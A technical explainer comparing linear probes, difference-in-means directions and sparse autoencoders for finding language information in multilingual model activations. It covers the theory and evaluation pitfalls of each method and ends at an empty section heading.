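# Linear probes and sparse autoencoders for finding language information in model activations, and when to trust each

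## The two methods and the question they are asked

A large language model continues a text by computing a probability for every possible next piece, picking one, and repeating. Models trained on many languages can read a question in one language and answer in another, though no programmer writes a separate French or Hindi module. Any information such a model records about the language in use is in its activations, the numbers it computes along the way. Researchers look for this information with tools such as linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labelled examples, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which break the activations into many simpler parts and are trained without labels.

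A language model that reads "Le chat dort sur le canapé" continues in French, and if it reads "The cat is sleeping on the sofa" it continues in English. The two sentences mean the same thing, so something in the computation must distinguish the languages. There is some evidence that meaning and language are partly separate inside the model. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that when Claude was asked for the opposite of "small" in different languages, the same internal features for smallness and oppositeness became active, and the resulting concept of largeness was output in the language of the question. If the concept is shared, the information that the answer should be "grand" and not "large" must come from elsewhere. Where does the model represent that the text is French, and in what form?

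Language is a convenient property to search for because labels are easy to get and parallel collections such as FLORES-200, which contains the same sentences in 200 languages, keep the meaning roughly fixed while the language varies. Most of the direct evidence comes from open models with about 1 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers learned in training), and it may not apply to larger ones.

### Tokens, layers and activations

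A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) defines an activation as the fixed-length vector that the model has for each token at each layer, a definition that applies to any text as well as code. *Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) studies Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with 34 layers and vectors of 2,560 numbers. In that model, a sentence of 20 tokens produces 680 activations to search.

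Each layer reads a running vector, the residual stream, and adds its result to it. Most studies of language information take their activations from this stream. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) instead uses activations from the feed-forward network inside each layer, so its findings may not hold for the stream as a whole.

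The choice of token also matters. The activation at the last token can include information from all the tokens before it. An average over all the tokens usually gives a steadier signal, because every French word contributes a little, but it cannot show whether the information was present when the model predicted its next word.

### Input language, output language and script

"This is French" can mean that the text so far is French, that the next word will be French, or that the text is written in letters French uses. All three are true when a model reads French and continues in French, so we cannot distinguish them using ordinary text.

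A translation prompt separates the input language from the output language. Qian and Scherrer's template has the name of the source language, a colon and the sentence, then on the next line the name of the target language and another colon. Five worked examples come before it. At the final colon of a French-to-Swedish item, the model has just read a French sentence and the next word should be Swedish. If a probe trained on plain French and plain Swedish text is applied at that colon, its training data doesn't determine which language it will predict, because the input and output languages were always the same in that data.

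The output language can also differ from the language a prompt requests. *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for controlling which language a model writes, includes a Russian question followed by the instruction "Respond in English". Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, answered in Russian. Word order and word choice may also need to be treated separately, since *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) reports that models doing translation set up the target language's word order before they produce its words.

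People write Hindi both in its native Devanagari script and, informally, in Latin letters, so the script can change while the language stays the same. *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification* (Benton, Gutkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the sentence इनमें 33 स्कूल पिछले साल ही बंद हुए हैं, "Of these, 33 schools were closed last year alone". One of its romanized versions is "inmein 33 school pichhale saal hii bund hue hain". Another spells several of the same words differently, because romanized Hindi has no standard spelling.

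Language identification software is much less accurate on romanized text. Benton and colleagues report that, on a benchmark of Indian languages, the best earlier systems were right nearly 99% of the time on native scripts and just over 80% on romanized text. Their own best system reached 88.2% on romanized text by F1, a score that combines missed and false identifications. Hindi and Urdu are easy to distinguish when written in Devanagari and Perso-Arabic, but very hard in Latin letters. So a classifier that separates Hindi from English may be detecting little more than Devanagari, and a probe on a model's activations may be doing the same.

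The separation also exists on the output side. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B a Hindi question about time management, written in Devanagari, and added a vector to its activations. The model answered in Hindi, but in Latin letters.

### Linear probes and difference in means

A linear probe takes an activation h and returns the probability p that it came from, say, French text:

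p = σ(w · h + b)

The probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant b. The function σ squashes the total into the range from 0 to 1, so a total of 0 becomes 0.5 and a total of 2 becomes 0.88. The weights w form a vector with as many entries as the activation, so they define a direction in activation space. The probe is linear because its output depends only on how far the activation lies along that direction.

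Training requires labelled activations, with y = 1 for French and y = 0 for anything else. It adjusts w and b to make the binary cross-entropy, averaged over the examples, as small as possible:

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

A French example with p = 0.88 has a loss of 0.13, and one with p = 0.12 has a loss of 2.1, so confident mistakes increase the loss most. *CLaS-Bench* trained a probe of this kind for each language and layer, using 100,000 activations from the target language and 100,000 from other languages. A probe for many languages at once has one weight vector per language and predicts the language with the highest total.

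Difference in means, or DiffMean, gets a direction with less machinery:

Δ = (mean of h over French text) − (mean of h over comparison text)

Δ is computed without training, by subtracting one average activation from another. *CLaS-Bench* averaged over 10 million tokens per language and compared two languages at a time. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compared each language with all the others together. Δ and the probe's weight vector w can point in quite different directions even on the same data, because a probe learns to use anything that separates the labelled classes, whether or not it affects what the model does.

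### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE is a small network with two halves. The encoder turns an activation into a much longer list of feature strengths, f, nearly all of them zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from that list. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, write the usual form as follows, with ĥ for the rebuilt activation:

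f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder computes a weighted sum for each feature and applies ReLU, which sets negative results to zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's strength by that feature's direction, then adds up the results and a constant vector. These directions make up the SAE's dictionary, and each SAE feature is one entry in it. Dictionaries are large. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (Chou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used one with 16,384 entries per layer. Qian and Scherrer used one with about 262,000 entries for the 2,560-number activations of Gemma 3 4B, and roughly 100 to 150 of them were active at a time.

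Training sees only activations, with no note of which language they came from, and it balances accurate rebuilding against the use of few features:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (penalty for active features)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version, and λ sets the weight given to sparsity relative to accuracy. In the oldest common variant, the penalty is the L1 norm, the sum of the feature strengths. It drives weak features to zero but also shrinks the strong ones, as Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) note in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. A TopK SAE keeps the K largest strengths and discards the rest. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature, sets strengths below it to zero and leaves those above it unchanged.

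No SAE variant reconstructs the activation perfectly. Operations on the features cannot access or change the reconstruction error, ε = h − ĥ, including any language information in it. Qian and Scherrer measured fidelity as 1 − ‖ĥ − h‖ / ‖h‖ and got 0.90 to 0.96 on Gemma, so the norm of the error was 4 to 10% of the activation's norm. An experimenter who edits a feature and then feeds the model ĥ in place of h also discards ε, and may wrongly attribute damage from that loss to the feature. Adding ε back after the edit, as *CLaS-Bench* does, avoids this problem.

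### Where the labels come in

SAEs are trained without supervision, but people use supervision to find a French feature among an SAE's thousands of unnamed ones. People often contrast supervised probes with unsupervised SAEs, which is accurate for how an SAE is trained but not for how a feature is found.

Deng and colleagues ran parallel text in ten languages through several models and computed, for every feature, its mean strength on one language minus its mean strength on the others. They classified the features with the largest gap as language-specific. Chou and colleagues compared feature strengths on English sentences and on their translations. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, 2025) used how often a feature is active in each language. All three methods require the text to be sorted by language first.

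Difference in means has the opposite labelling problem. *CLaS-Bench* classes it as "unsupervised", which is fair in the narrow sense that it trains no classifier. But it uses the same information as a probe, if only to compute averages, because an average for French requires text that someone has marked as French.

The remaining difference is when the labels are used. Labels determine the direction that a probe or DiffMean finds, so it can be any direction, including one that fits an accident of the labelled data. An SAE's directions are fixed before any labels are used, and the labels only select among them. This gives some protection against fitting accidents, though a feature for Devanagari would still score very well as a feature for Hindi. It also means that a language direction missing from the SAE's dictionary cannot be selected. SAE selection can work with little labelled text. Deng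 and colleagues ranked their features on the first 100 entries of the parallel set.

The two methods can also be combined. Al Ghussin and colleagues compute difference in means on SAE feature strengths as well as on raw activations, so choosing between the methods is partly a matter of choosing which coordinates to use.

### Ablation, steering and patching

Probes and SAEs can read an activation without changing it. To find out what the activation does, researchers change it while the model runs.

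Deng and colleagues ablate, or remove, a whole direction d of length 1 using the formula h′ = h − d(d · h), which subtracts the part of the activation h that lies along d. Qian and Scherrer subtract only what a given feature contributes, which is its strength times its direction. Because feature directions overlap, removing the whole direction also removes what other features contribute along it.

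Steering adds a scaled vector αv to the activation h, giving h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. The vector v can be a probe's weights, a difference in means or an SAE feature's direction, so steering can be used to compare the methods directly.

Activation patching does not require a direction. A researcher runs the model on two prompts and copies an activation from one run into the other, at the same layer and a matching position. Qian and Scherrer copy a single vector at the final colon of the translation prompt. If the source run was going to produce English and the patched run switches to English, the copied vector carried enough information to set the output language.

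### What it would mean to find "this is French"

A researcher who announces that a method has found the French direction in a model could be making any of three claims, and each asks for more than the one before:

1. The information can be decoded. Some rule applied to the activation predicts the language of text that played no part in fitting the rule.
2. The direction tracks language, and not a correlate such as script, frequent words or subject matter.
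3. The model uses the direction. What lies along it helps determine what the model writes.

Accuracy on new text helps show whether the information can be decoded. Control runs with random labels or untrained models show how much of that accuracy would occur anyway. Changes to the input, such as romanizing Hindi or shuffling its words, test whether the direction tracks language. Ablation tests whether the model depends on the direction. Steering tests whether moving activations along the direction is enough to change the output, and patching tests whether inserting activations from the model's own runs has the same effect. Theory bears on all three claims by showing what each method could recover under stated assumptions.

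Two ways of decoding language from the same activations can disagree. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) used one method that measured how closely the activations resembled those of each input language, and another that passed them through the model's own output layer to see which language's words came out. An activation may lie closest to the French cluster and still not yield French words.

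It is a larger step to conclude that a model uses the information that can be decoded from its activations. A good predictor need not correspond to any variable the model uses (Lamsiyah et al.). The residual stream carries a lot of information at once, and later layers may ignore much of it. Even evidence that the model uses a direction doesn't establish what that direction represents. If ablating a direction ruins a model's Hindi, the model depended on that direction, but the direction may represent the Devanagari script rather than the language. If ablating a direction has no effect, the model may still use the information, because it may hold the same information elsewhere.

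## What theory says each method can and cannot recover

A probe's weight vector w can differ from the difference in means Δ even with unlimited data and perfect training, because cancelling noise also makes a classifier more accurate. The probe therefore gives weight to any coordinate that helps cancel noise, including coordinates that contain no language information. SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations accurately and sparsely, and a dictionary can do both well without containing the variable that the model uses.

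### Where the best linear classifier points

Suppose that French and English activations each scatter around their own mean, and that the scatter has the same covariance matrix Σ in both languages. (Σ records how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together.) Along a direction w, the two means lie w · Δ apart and the noise has variance wᵀΣw. Linear discriminant analysis, a classical statistical method, chooses the w for which the gap is largest relative to the noise, which means maximizing

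(w · Δ)² / (wᵀΣw)

At the maximum the derivative is zero, and this requires Σw to be a multiple of Δ. Solving for w gives

w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δ

where ∝ means "is a multiple of". If the scatter is Gaussian, no classifier of any kind is more accurate than this one, and a logistic probe converges on the same direction as its training data grow.

Two coordinates are enough to see what the inverse covariance Σ⁻¹ does. Let z be +1 for French and −1 for English, and let the activation have the coordinates

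a = z + n

b = n + e

Here n is noise with variance 1 that appears in both coordinates, and e is a little extra noise with variance 0.01. Suppose also that the model reads only a. The mean of a differs by 2 between the languages and the mean of b does not differ at all, so Δ = (2, 0). Within each language, a has variance 1, b has variance 1.01 and their covariance is 1, which gives

Σ = [1, 1; 1, 1.01]

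Σ⁻¹ = [101, −100; −100, 100]

w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δ = (202, −200)

The best classifier therefore gives b almost as much weight as a, although b by itself contains no information about the language. Its score is 202a − 200b = 202z + 2n − 200e, so the shared noise n almost cancels. The remaining noise has a standard deviation of about 20 against a signal of 202, so the classifier is almost always right. A classifier that uses only a is right 84% of the time.

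As a steering vector, w does much worse. A step of length 1 along w moves a by only 0.71, and it moves b by −0.70. The probe's score also overstates the change in a. A step of length 1.42 takes the score from its typical English value to its typical French value, but takes a only from −1 to about 0. Moving a all the way to +1 takes a step of 2.81 and lowers b by 1.98. In natural French text, b stays within a few tenths of the value a − 1, so the steered activation is unlike anything the model would compute by itself, which is one reason an accurate probe can steer badly.

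Ablation along w also fails. It leaves about half of the language signal in a, enough to predict the language 69% of the time, and it adds 0.5z to b, which had no language information before. Ablation along Δ sets a to zero and leaves b unchanged.

### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists ran into this problem with classifiers trained on brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) describe a case almost identical to the one above in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. One channel records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first, with weights 1 and −1, so anyone who read the weights as a map of the brain would place the brain signal in both channels. In another example, only one channel differs between the two conditions, but the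 other gets twice as much weight. They warn that a surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue and miss the tissue that needed removing.

Haufe and colleagues distinguish a filter from a pattern. A filter is what one multiplies the data by to extract a signal, and a pattern describes how strongly the signal appears in each channel. For a single signal, they show that one can compute the pattern from the filter w:

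pattern ∝ Σₓw

Σₓ is the covariance of the data with both classes pooled. In the example above, it is [2, 1; 1, 1.01]. Multiplying it by (202, −200) gives the pattern (204, 0), which lies along a, as it should.

For two classes with equal scatter, the pattern is the difference between the class means, so DiffMean is a pattern, while a probe's weights are a filter. Haufe and colleagues note that filter weights can be interpreted directly only when the channels are uncorrelated, which they say is hardly ever true of brain data. The filter and pattern are exactly parallel only if the channels also have equal variances.

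The conversion cannot remove confounds in the training texts. If the French texts are mostly legal documents and the English ones are mostly fiction, Δ contains a legal component, and so will a pattern computed from a probe trained on the same texts.

### The direction a model writes and the direction it reads

The two-coordinate example assumes that the model reads only a. A trained model might well compute something like 202a − 200b instead, because cancelling noise would help a later layer as much as it helps a probe. Then w would be the direction the model reads, and Δ would still be the direction along which language changes the activation.

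Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, treat these as two separate hypotheses. Linear representation means that the activation is a sum of feature values zⱼ, each multiplied by its own representation vector rⱼ. Linear accessibility means that a probe vector pᵢ recovers the value of feature i by a weighted sum. Applying the probe vector gives

estimate of zᵢ = Σⱼ zⱼ (pᵢ · rⱼ)

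where Σⱼ is a sum over all features. The estimate is accurate if pᵢ · rᵢ is close to 1 and the products with every other feature's representation vector are close to 0. Nothing requires pᵢ and rᵢ to be parallel, and nothing requires the representation vectors of different features to be perpendicular to each other. "The French direction" may therefore refer to two different vectors.

Each SAE feature has an encoder vector, which reads from the residual stream, and a decoder vector, which writes into it. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) compares both vectors with the model's input and output vocabularies. In Gemma 2, the two vectors are closely aligned. In Llama-3.1-8B, features in early layers mostly recognize particular input tokens, while the share of features whose decoder vector promotes a coherent group of output tokens rises from near zero in the first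 layers to over 50% in the last. A feature that detects French input therefore need not promote French output, so it is worth checking which vector a study of language features has used.

In the two-coordinate example, adding Δ works however the model reads the two coordinates, because it changes a by exactly the difference between the languages and leaves b unchanged. This favours steering with a pattern rather than a filter, provided the pattern contains only language information.

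### Probes that use other features without needing them

So far, the probe has used b because b improved its accuracy. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe can use irrelevant features even when they add no accuracy. They make the probe's task easier by assuming that the activation has separate coordinates for the concept and for everything else, and that the concept's coordinates alone classify every training example correctly. The only assumption that makes the task harder is that the other coordinates also agree with the label on the examples closest to the boundary. A probe trained to leave the widest possible gap between the classes then gives those other coordinates nonzero weight.

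For example, suppose the hardest French example has a language coordinate of 1 and a topic coordinate of 0.5, and the hardest English example has −1 and −0.5. If the probe uses language alone, each example lies 1 away from the boundary. If it tilts toward the topic, along (1, 0.5), each lies 1.12 away. Training for the widest gap therefore favors the tilted probe, even though both probes are 100% accurate. The theorem covers only probes trained explicitly for the widest gap, but Kumar and colleagues point out that logistic training approaches the same solution on separable data if it runs long enough.

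They then work out what this means for iterative null-space projection, a removal method that trains a probe, projects out its direction and repeats. The first projection can mix the concept with the other features, just as ablating w added language information to b above. Further projections shrink the activation, and enough of them can erase everything in it.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on text classifiers that they had trained not to use the concept being removed, so removing it should have changed nothing. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". Whenever the task and concept labels were correlated in the data used for removal, accuracy eventually fell to random guessing. On two Twitter datasets it fell below 60%. Stopping early did not help. In a synthetic test where the labels agreed on 80%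 of examples, the classifier's accuracy dropped about seven rounds into the removal, and by then it depended on the concept more than it had at the start.

A drop in performance after probe-based removal therefore doesn't prove that the model was using the concept. If a researcher removes "French" with a series of probes and translation gets much worse, the probes may have removed much else too. The experiments used classifiers built on RoBERTa, an older text encoder, and on simple word vectors, so they don't show how large the effect is in generative models.

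### When a labelled direction is the right one

DiffMean recovers the language direction under fairly mild assumptions. Write the activation as h = zv + r, where z is 1 for French and −1 for English, v is the direction along which language changes the activation, and r is everything else. If r has the same average in both languages, it cancels when we subtract the English mean from the French mean, so the difference is Δ = 2v. Correlations within r do not matter. Parallel text helps keep the average meaning the same across languages, but not the script, which usually changes with the language.

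Under the same assumption, a probe's direction equals v if the noise is uncorrelated across coordinates and equally large in all of them, because Σ⁻¹ then only rescales Δ. The probe must also avoid the accidental correlations near the boundary that Kumar and colleagues describe. Both results concern v, the direction in which the model writes language information, and neither implies that any later layer uses it.

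### What the SAE objective rewards

Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that recovering a particular structure is a separate goal from minimizing an SAE's loss. The squared reconstruction error in that loss weights coordinates a and b equally, even though the model in the example doesn't use b.

The loss also depends on a component's size, regardless of its effect on the model. Suppose the activation has a component of strength s along a French direction of length 1, perpendicular to everything else. A feature that rebuilds it with strength f adds (s − f)² + λf to the loss. This is smallest when f = s − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.5, a component of strength 1 gets a feature strength of 0.75, and a component of strength 0.2 gets none. Leaving out the small component lowers the SAE's loss even if later layers are very sensitive to it.

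### Absorption

A more serious problem arises when one feature implies another. For example, a feature for French definite articles ("le", "la" and "les") is active only when the text is French. Let f and g be perpendicular unit vectors for "French" and "French article". On the token "le", the activation contains f + g.

An SAE with one feature for each direction rebuilds f + g with two strengths of 1, for an L1 penalty of 2. It could instead use a merged feature with direction (f + g)/√2, which also has length 1, at strength √2. This rebuilds the same activation with a penalty of only about 1.41. The "French" feature is then inactive on French articles but still active on other French words. Its encoder can do this by taking the dot product of the activation with f − g, which gives 1 on an ordinary French word and 1 − 1 = 0 on a French article.

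Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* and proved that it lowers the loss. Their proof does not require the merged direction to have length 1, so the sparsity penalty falls steadily from 2 to 1 as more of the general feature moves into the specific one, while reconstruction stays perfect. The average reduction is larger when the specific feature occurs more often.

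They also trained SAEs on artificial activations built from four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When a specific feature occurred only together with a more general one, the SAE's version of the general feature was inactive whenever the specific feature was active.

The same thing happened with spelling in Gemma-2-2B. One SAE feature appeared to detect tokens that start with S fairly accurately (F1 of 0.81), but it was inactive on the token "short", for which the SAE had a separate feature. That feature pointed toward "starts with S" only about a fifth as much as the main one, but it was about five times as strong on this token, so it contributed a similar amount. Ablating it had a large effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. The effect disappeared when Chanin and colleagues removed the part that pointed toward "starts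 with S" before ablating the feature, so the model was using this information even though the main feature was inactive.

They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably underestimates absorption because it counts only cases where the main feature is completely inactive and a single other feature dominates. The measure also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the spelling information to another token.

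Absorption can also be partial. In an artificial test where the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general feature dropped from 1.00 to 0.67 when both were present. The word "monsieur", which is mostly French but also appears in English novels, could similarly weaken a French feature without switching it off. These experiments used spelling and artificial data, so they don't measure how much absorption affects language features. But language meets the condition for absorption unusually well, since a feature for almost any distinctively French word or ending implies French. Ablating the main French feature could therefore leave much of the French information in other features.

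### Splitting and hedging

Feature splitting is less harmful. A general feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, and together they still cover every case. Chanin and colleagues found one Gemma feature for tokens starting with lowercase "l" and another for uppercase "L". They detect such splits by training a probe on the best k features and checking whether adding one more raises F1 by more than 0.03. A French feature might similarly split into one for formal French and one for conversational French. A study that selects only the top-scoring feature would then find and ablate only one of the two.

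Narrow dictionaries have the opposite problem. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, show that an SAE with too few features mixes several correlated true features into one. They gave an SAE a single feature to represent two true ones. If the two were independent, it learned one of them correctly. If one tended to occur without the other, it learned that one minus a portion of the other, and a stronger sparsity penalty did not help.

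Languages are strongly anti-correlated, because French text is rarely also Hindi. If an SAE has a French feature but no Hindi feature, the result suggests that its French direction will include a negative component along the Hindi direction. Adding the SAE's French direction to an activation would then add French and subtract some Hindi.

The SAE's constant vector had a similar defect in these experiments. For any feature missing from the dictionary, it absorbed a share equal to the feature's frequency. In an SAE trained mainly on English, much of the information that a text is in English could therefore end up in the constant, where a search through the features would not find it.

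One test of hedging in Gemma-2-2B added 64 features to a trained SAE, trained it further and measured how far the old features shifted along the new ones. Hedging was far worse at widths of 4,096 and below, but it remained at 65,536, the largest width tested. Absorption increases with width, so changing the width reduces one error but increases the other. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size to reduce absorption, show more hedging because their inner dictionaries are narrow.

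### Features that are active on nearly every token

Language is hard to represent sparsely because it usually stays the same throughout a sentence. A feature for French should be active on nearly every word of a French sentence, while a feature for French verbs is active on only a few. Each activation adds to the SAE's sparsity penalty or, in a TopK SAE, uses one of the K features allowed to be active on that token.

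Researchers have disagreed about what such dense features are. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that the two densest features in SAEs for GPT-2 small always tracked position in the text and were active on roughly 35 to 40% of tokens. Some dense features came in pairs with nearly opposite directions, and the paper conjectures that these pairs were symptoms of failed optimization.

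Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense features come from the training procedure or from the model's activations. When they removed the subspace spanned by the dense features and trained new SAEs on what remained, few new dense features emerged, which suggests that the density comes from the activations. They linked different dense features to position, parts of speech and the model's uncertainty about the next token, among other things. A filter that discards frequently active features as noise could therefore discard a real language feature.

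### When a sparse dictionary is identifiable

Suppose each activation is a sum of a few true feature directions. The dictionary of these directions is identifiable if the activations determine it uniquely, apart from the order and scale of its entries. If it isn't identifiable, two SAEs could fit the same activations equally well even though only one has a French feature.

One classical condition uses the spark of a dictionary, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. If at most k features are active at a time, the code for each activation is unique when

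spark > 2k

If two different codes with k active features gave the same activation, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2k directions that adds up to zero. A spark above 2k rules this out. *Position* (2025), which argues that SAE research should prioritize consistent features, explains that recovering the dictionary itself also requires the features to occur in varied enough combinations.

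For activations of 2,560 numbers, the spark condition allows at most k = 1,280, because any 2,561 directions are linearly dependent. This limit is well above the 100 to 150 active features that Qian and Scherrer observed in Gemma 3 4B. But a single pair of exactly opposite directions reduces the spark to 2, and the condition then fails even for k = 1. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that related conditions require the directions not to be too similar, and that it is poorly understood whether the dictionaries SAEs learn satisfy them.

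Even with a perfect dictionary, the feature strengths still have to be computed. Classical theory finds them by solving a separate optimization problem for each activation. An SAE's encoder instead makes one nearly linear pass, which the same paper argues is not expressive enough to reproduce those solutions. Garg and colleagues show that, with m possible features and k active, nonlinear decoding needs a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k), while linear decoding needs roughly k² log m. Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly doubles the dimensions needed for nonlinear decoding and quadruples those needed for linear decoding. Adding a constant and an activation function to linear decoding, as an SAE encoder does, barely helps.

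*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the true features minimize the SAE loss under three strong assumptions: the dictionary is wide enough, the true directions have no positive overlap, and the features are extremely sparse. That solution is also unique if the dictionary has exactly as many entries as there are true features. In the limit of extreme sparsity, almost every activation contains at most one feature. Language breaks this assumption, since the activation for a French word for "cat" should contain both a French feature and a feature about cats. When features are less sparse, the paper finds that SAEs can shrink or lose them.

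*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) allows several features to be active at once, up to a fixed maximum, and covers the realistic case of more features than dimensions. It does not assume that the number of features is known. Its theorem identifies the minimal set of features that accounts for the data. If all the Hindi in a corpus is in Devanagari, one feature is enough for both the language and the script, so a minimal dictionary need not separate them.

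Tests on artificial data with known features show how much an SAE's settings matter. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment with 128 true features in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them with K = 20 but only 23.4% with K = 50. For a language model, we have no list of true features to check against, so we can't directly tell whether a given K is right for finding French.

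## How accurately each method reads language from activations

Decoding language from SAE features requires scoring the features to decide which ones count as French, for example. A linear probe doesn't need this step. The other steps are the same for both methods, and small choices in them can determine which method appears more accurate.

### Setting up a decoding study

The usual starting point is parallel text, such as FLORES+, the current version of FLORES-200. Using translations of the same sentences removes most differences in subject matter between languages. Cohere Labs' *Inside Tiny Aya*, a community blog post about a multilingual model, notes that the same names and Latin-script technical terms appear in every language in FLORES, so even a Hindi sentence can contain Latin letters.

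The researcher then runs each sentence through the model and saves activations from one layer. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) save only the last token's activation in most of their experiments. *AbsTopK* (2025) proposes a new kind of SAE, and its 35 test tasks include language identification. It averages over up to 128 tokens and finds this slightly better than taking each feature's maximum. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tries both the last token and the average.

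The last token of a text is often a punctuation mark, so a classifier that uses the activations at that token can end up detecting punctuation instead of the intended property. One SAE feature that Kantamneni and colleagues examined separated ChatGPT's text from human text with an AUC of 0.82. (AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) But the feature was active mainly on punctuation, and ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop, while the human texts more often ended in a space. A language probe could go wrong in the same way, since Hindi sentences traditionally end in "।" and Chinese ones in "。", but removing the final mark prevents this.

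Researchers should choose the layer using validation data and use the test data only once. If they test all 34 layers of a model and report the best score, it will be too high, because some layers do well by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues chose layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B because ordinary probes did best there, then trained their SAE probes on the same layer, which may slightly favour the ordinary probes.

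All translations of a sentence belong together, in either the training data or the test data. With a random split, a probe may be trained on a French sentence about a volcano and tested on its Spanish translation. If the probe has learned to associate volcanoes with French, it will misclassify the Spanish version, and the score will partly measure that association. Exact duplicates cause a simpler problem, which *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* avoids by removing test texts that also appear in the training data.

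A stricter test uses sentences from a different source than the training data. Sentences from one collection share a style and a way of writing names and numbers, and a probe can use any of these that happen to differ between the languages. Accuracy on the training sentences means very little, because a probe on activations of 2,560 numbers can normally separate 2,000 sentences perfectly even if their labels are random.

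### Scoring features by their mean strength

Deng and colleagues write their score for a feature and a language L as ν:

ν = (mean strength on L) − (average of the mean strengths on the other languages)

Deng and colleagues tested sparse autoencoder features on ten languages. In layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, the top feature scored well above all the others for most languages, though for a few the second feature also scored high. A randomly chosen feature scored close to zero. They conclude that one feature is usually enough to capture a language.

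Because ν averages over the other languages, a single feature can score well for two languages. For example, if a feature has a mean strength of 10 on French, 10 on Spanish and 0 on the other eight languages, its average over the nine languages other than French is 1.1. Its ν is therefore 8.9 for French, and the same for Spanish. In practice, the second-ranked French feature was also among the top two for Spanish in six layers of Gemma 2 2B.

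The score also depends on scale. A feature with strength 50 on French and 40 on everything else gets ν = 10, while a feature with strength 5 on French and 0 on everything else gets ν = 5, although the second is a much better sign that the text is French.

### Scoring features by entropy

Before SAEs, researchers looked for language information in subspaces of activation space and in single neurons. The subspace approach extends difference in means to many languages. For ten languages, all the differences between their average activations fit in a subspace of at most nine dimensions.

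SAE researchers took their other main score from work on neurons. Tang and colleagues (2024) measured how often each feed-forward neuron was active in each language, and selected the 1% of neurons whose activity was most concentrated in a few languages. Kojima and colleagues (2024) showed that changing such neurons can control the output language. But a neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and Andrylie and colleagues give this as their reason for using SAE features instead in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*.

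Tang and colleagues' score is language activation probability entropy, or LAPE. Let pₖ be the share of tokens in language k on which a feature is active. Dividing each rate by the sum of all the rates gives numbers qₖ that add up to 1, and LAPE is their entropy:

qₖ = pₖ / Σⱼ pⱼ

LAPE = −Σₖ qₖ ln qₖ

For example, if a feature is active on 80% of French tokens and on 2% of tokens in each of three other languages, the four rates add up to 0.86, so q is 0.930 for French and 0.023 for each of the others. French contributes 0.067 to the entropy and each other language contributes 0.087, for a total of 0.33 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural). A feature equally active in all four languages has an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39 nats. A low LAPE therefore means the feature is active mostly in one language.

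LAPE ignores how strong a feature is, so a feature with strength 10 on French tokens and 0.1 on English tokens looks the same in both languages. It also ignores how often the feature is active overall. The rates 0.0080, 0.0002, 0.0002 and 0.0002 also give a score of 0.33, though a feature that is inactive on more than 99% of French tokens can hardly represent that a text is French.

To exclude rarely active neurons, Tang and colleagues set a minimum activation rate at the 95th percentile of all rates, which was about 0.5 in Llama 2 70B. SAE features are so sparse that the same percentile is 0.0007, which excludes almost nothing. The SAE version, SAE-LAPE, therefore keeps only features that are active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of the examples in at least one language. It counts a feature as specific to every language in which the feature's rate is at least half its highest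 rate, and selects the features that are specific to exactly one language.

This is stricter than ν about shared features, but a feature that is active on 80% of Portuguese tokens and 39% of Spanish tokens would still count as specific to Portuguese.

### Language identification with SAE-LAPE

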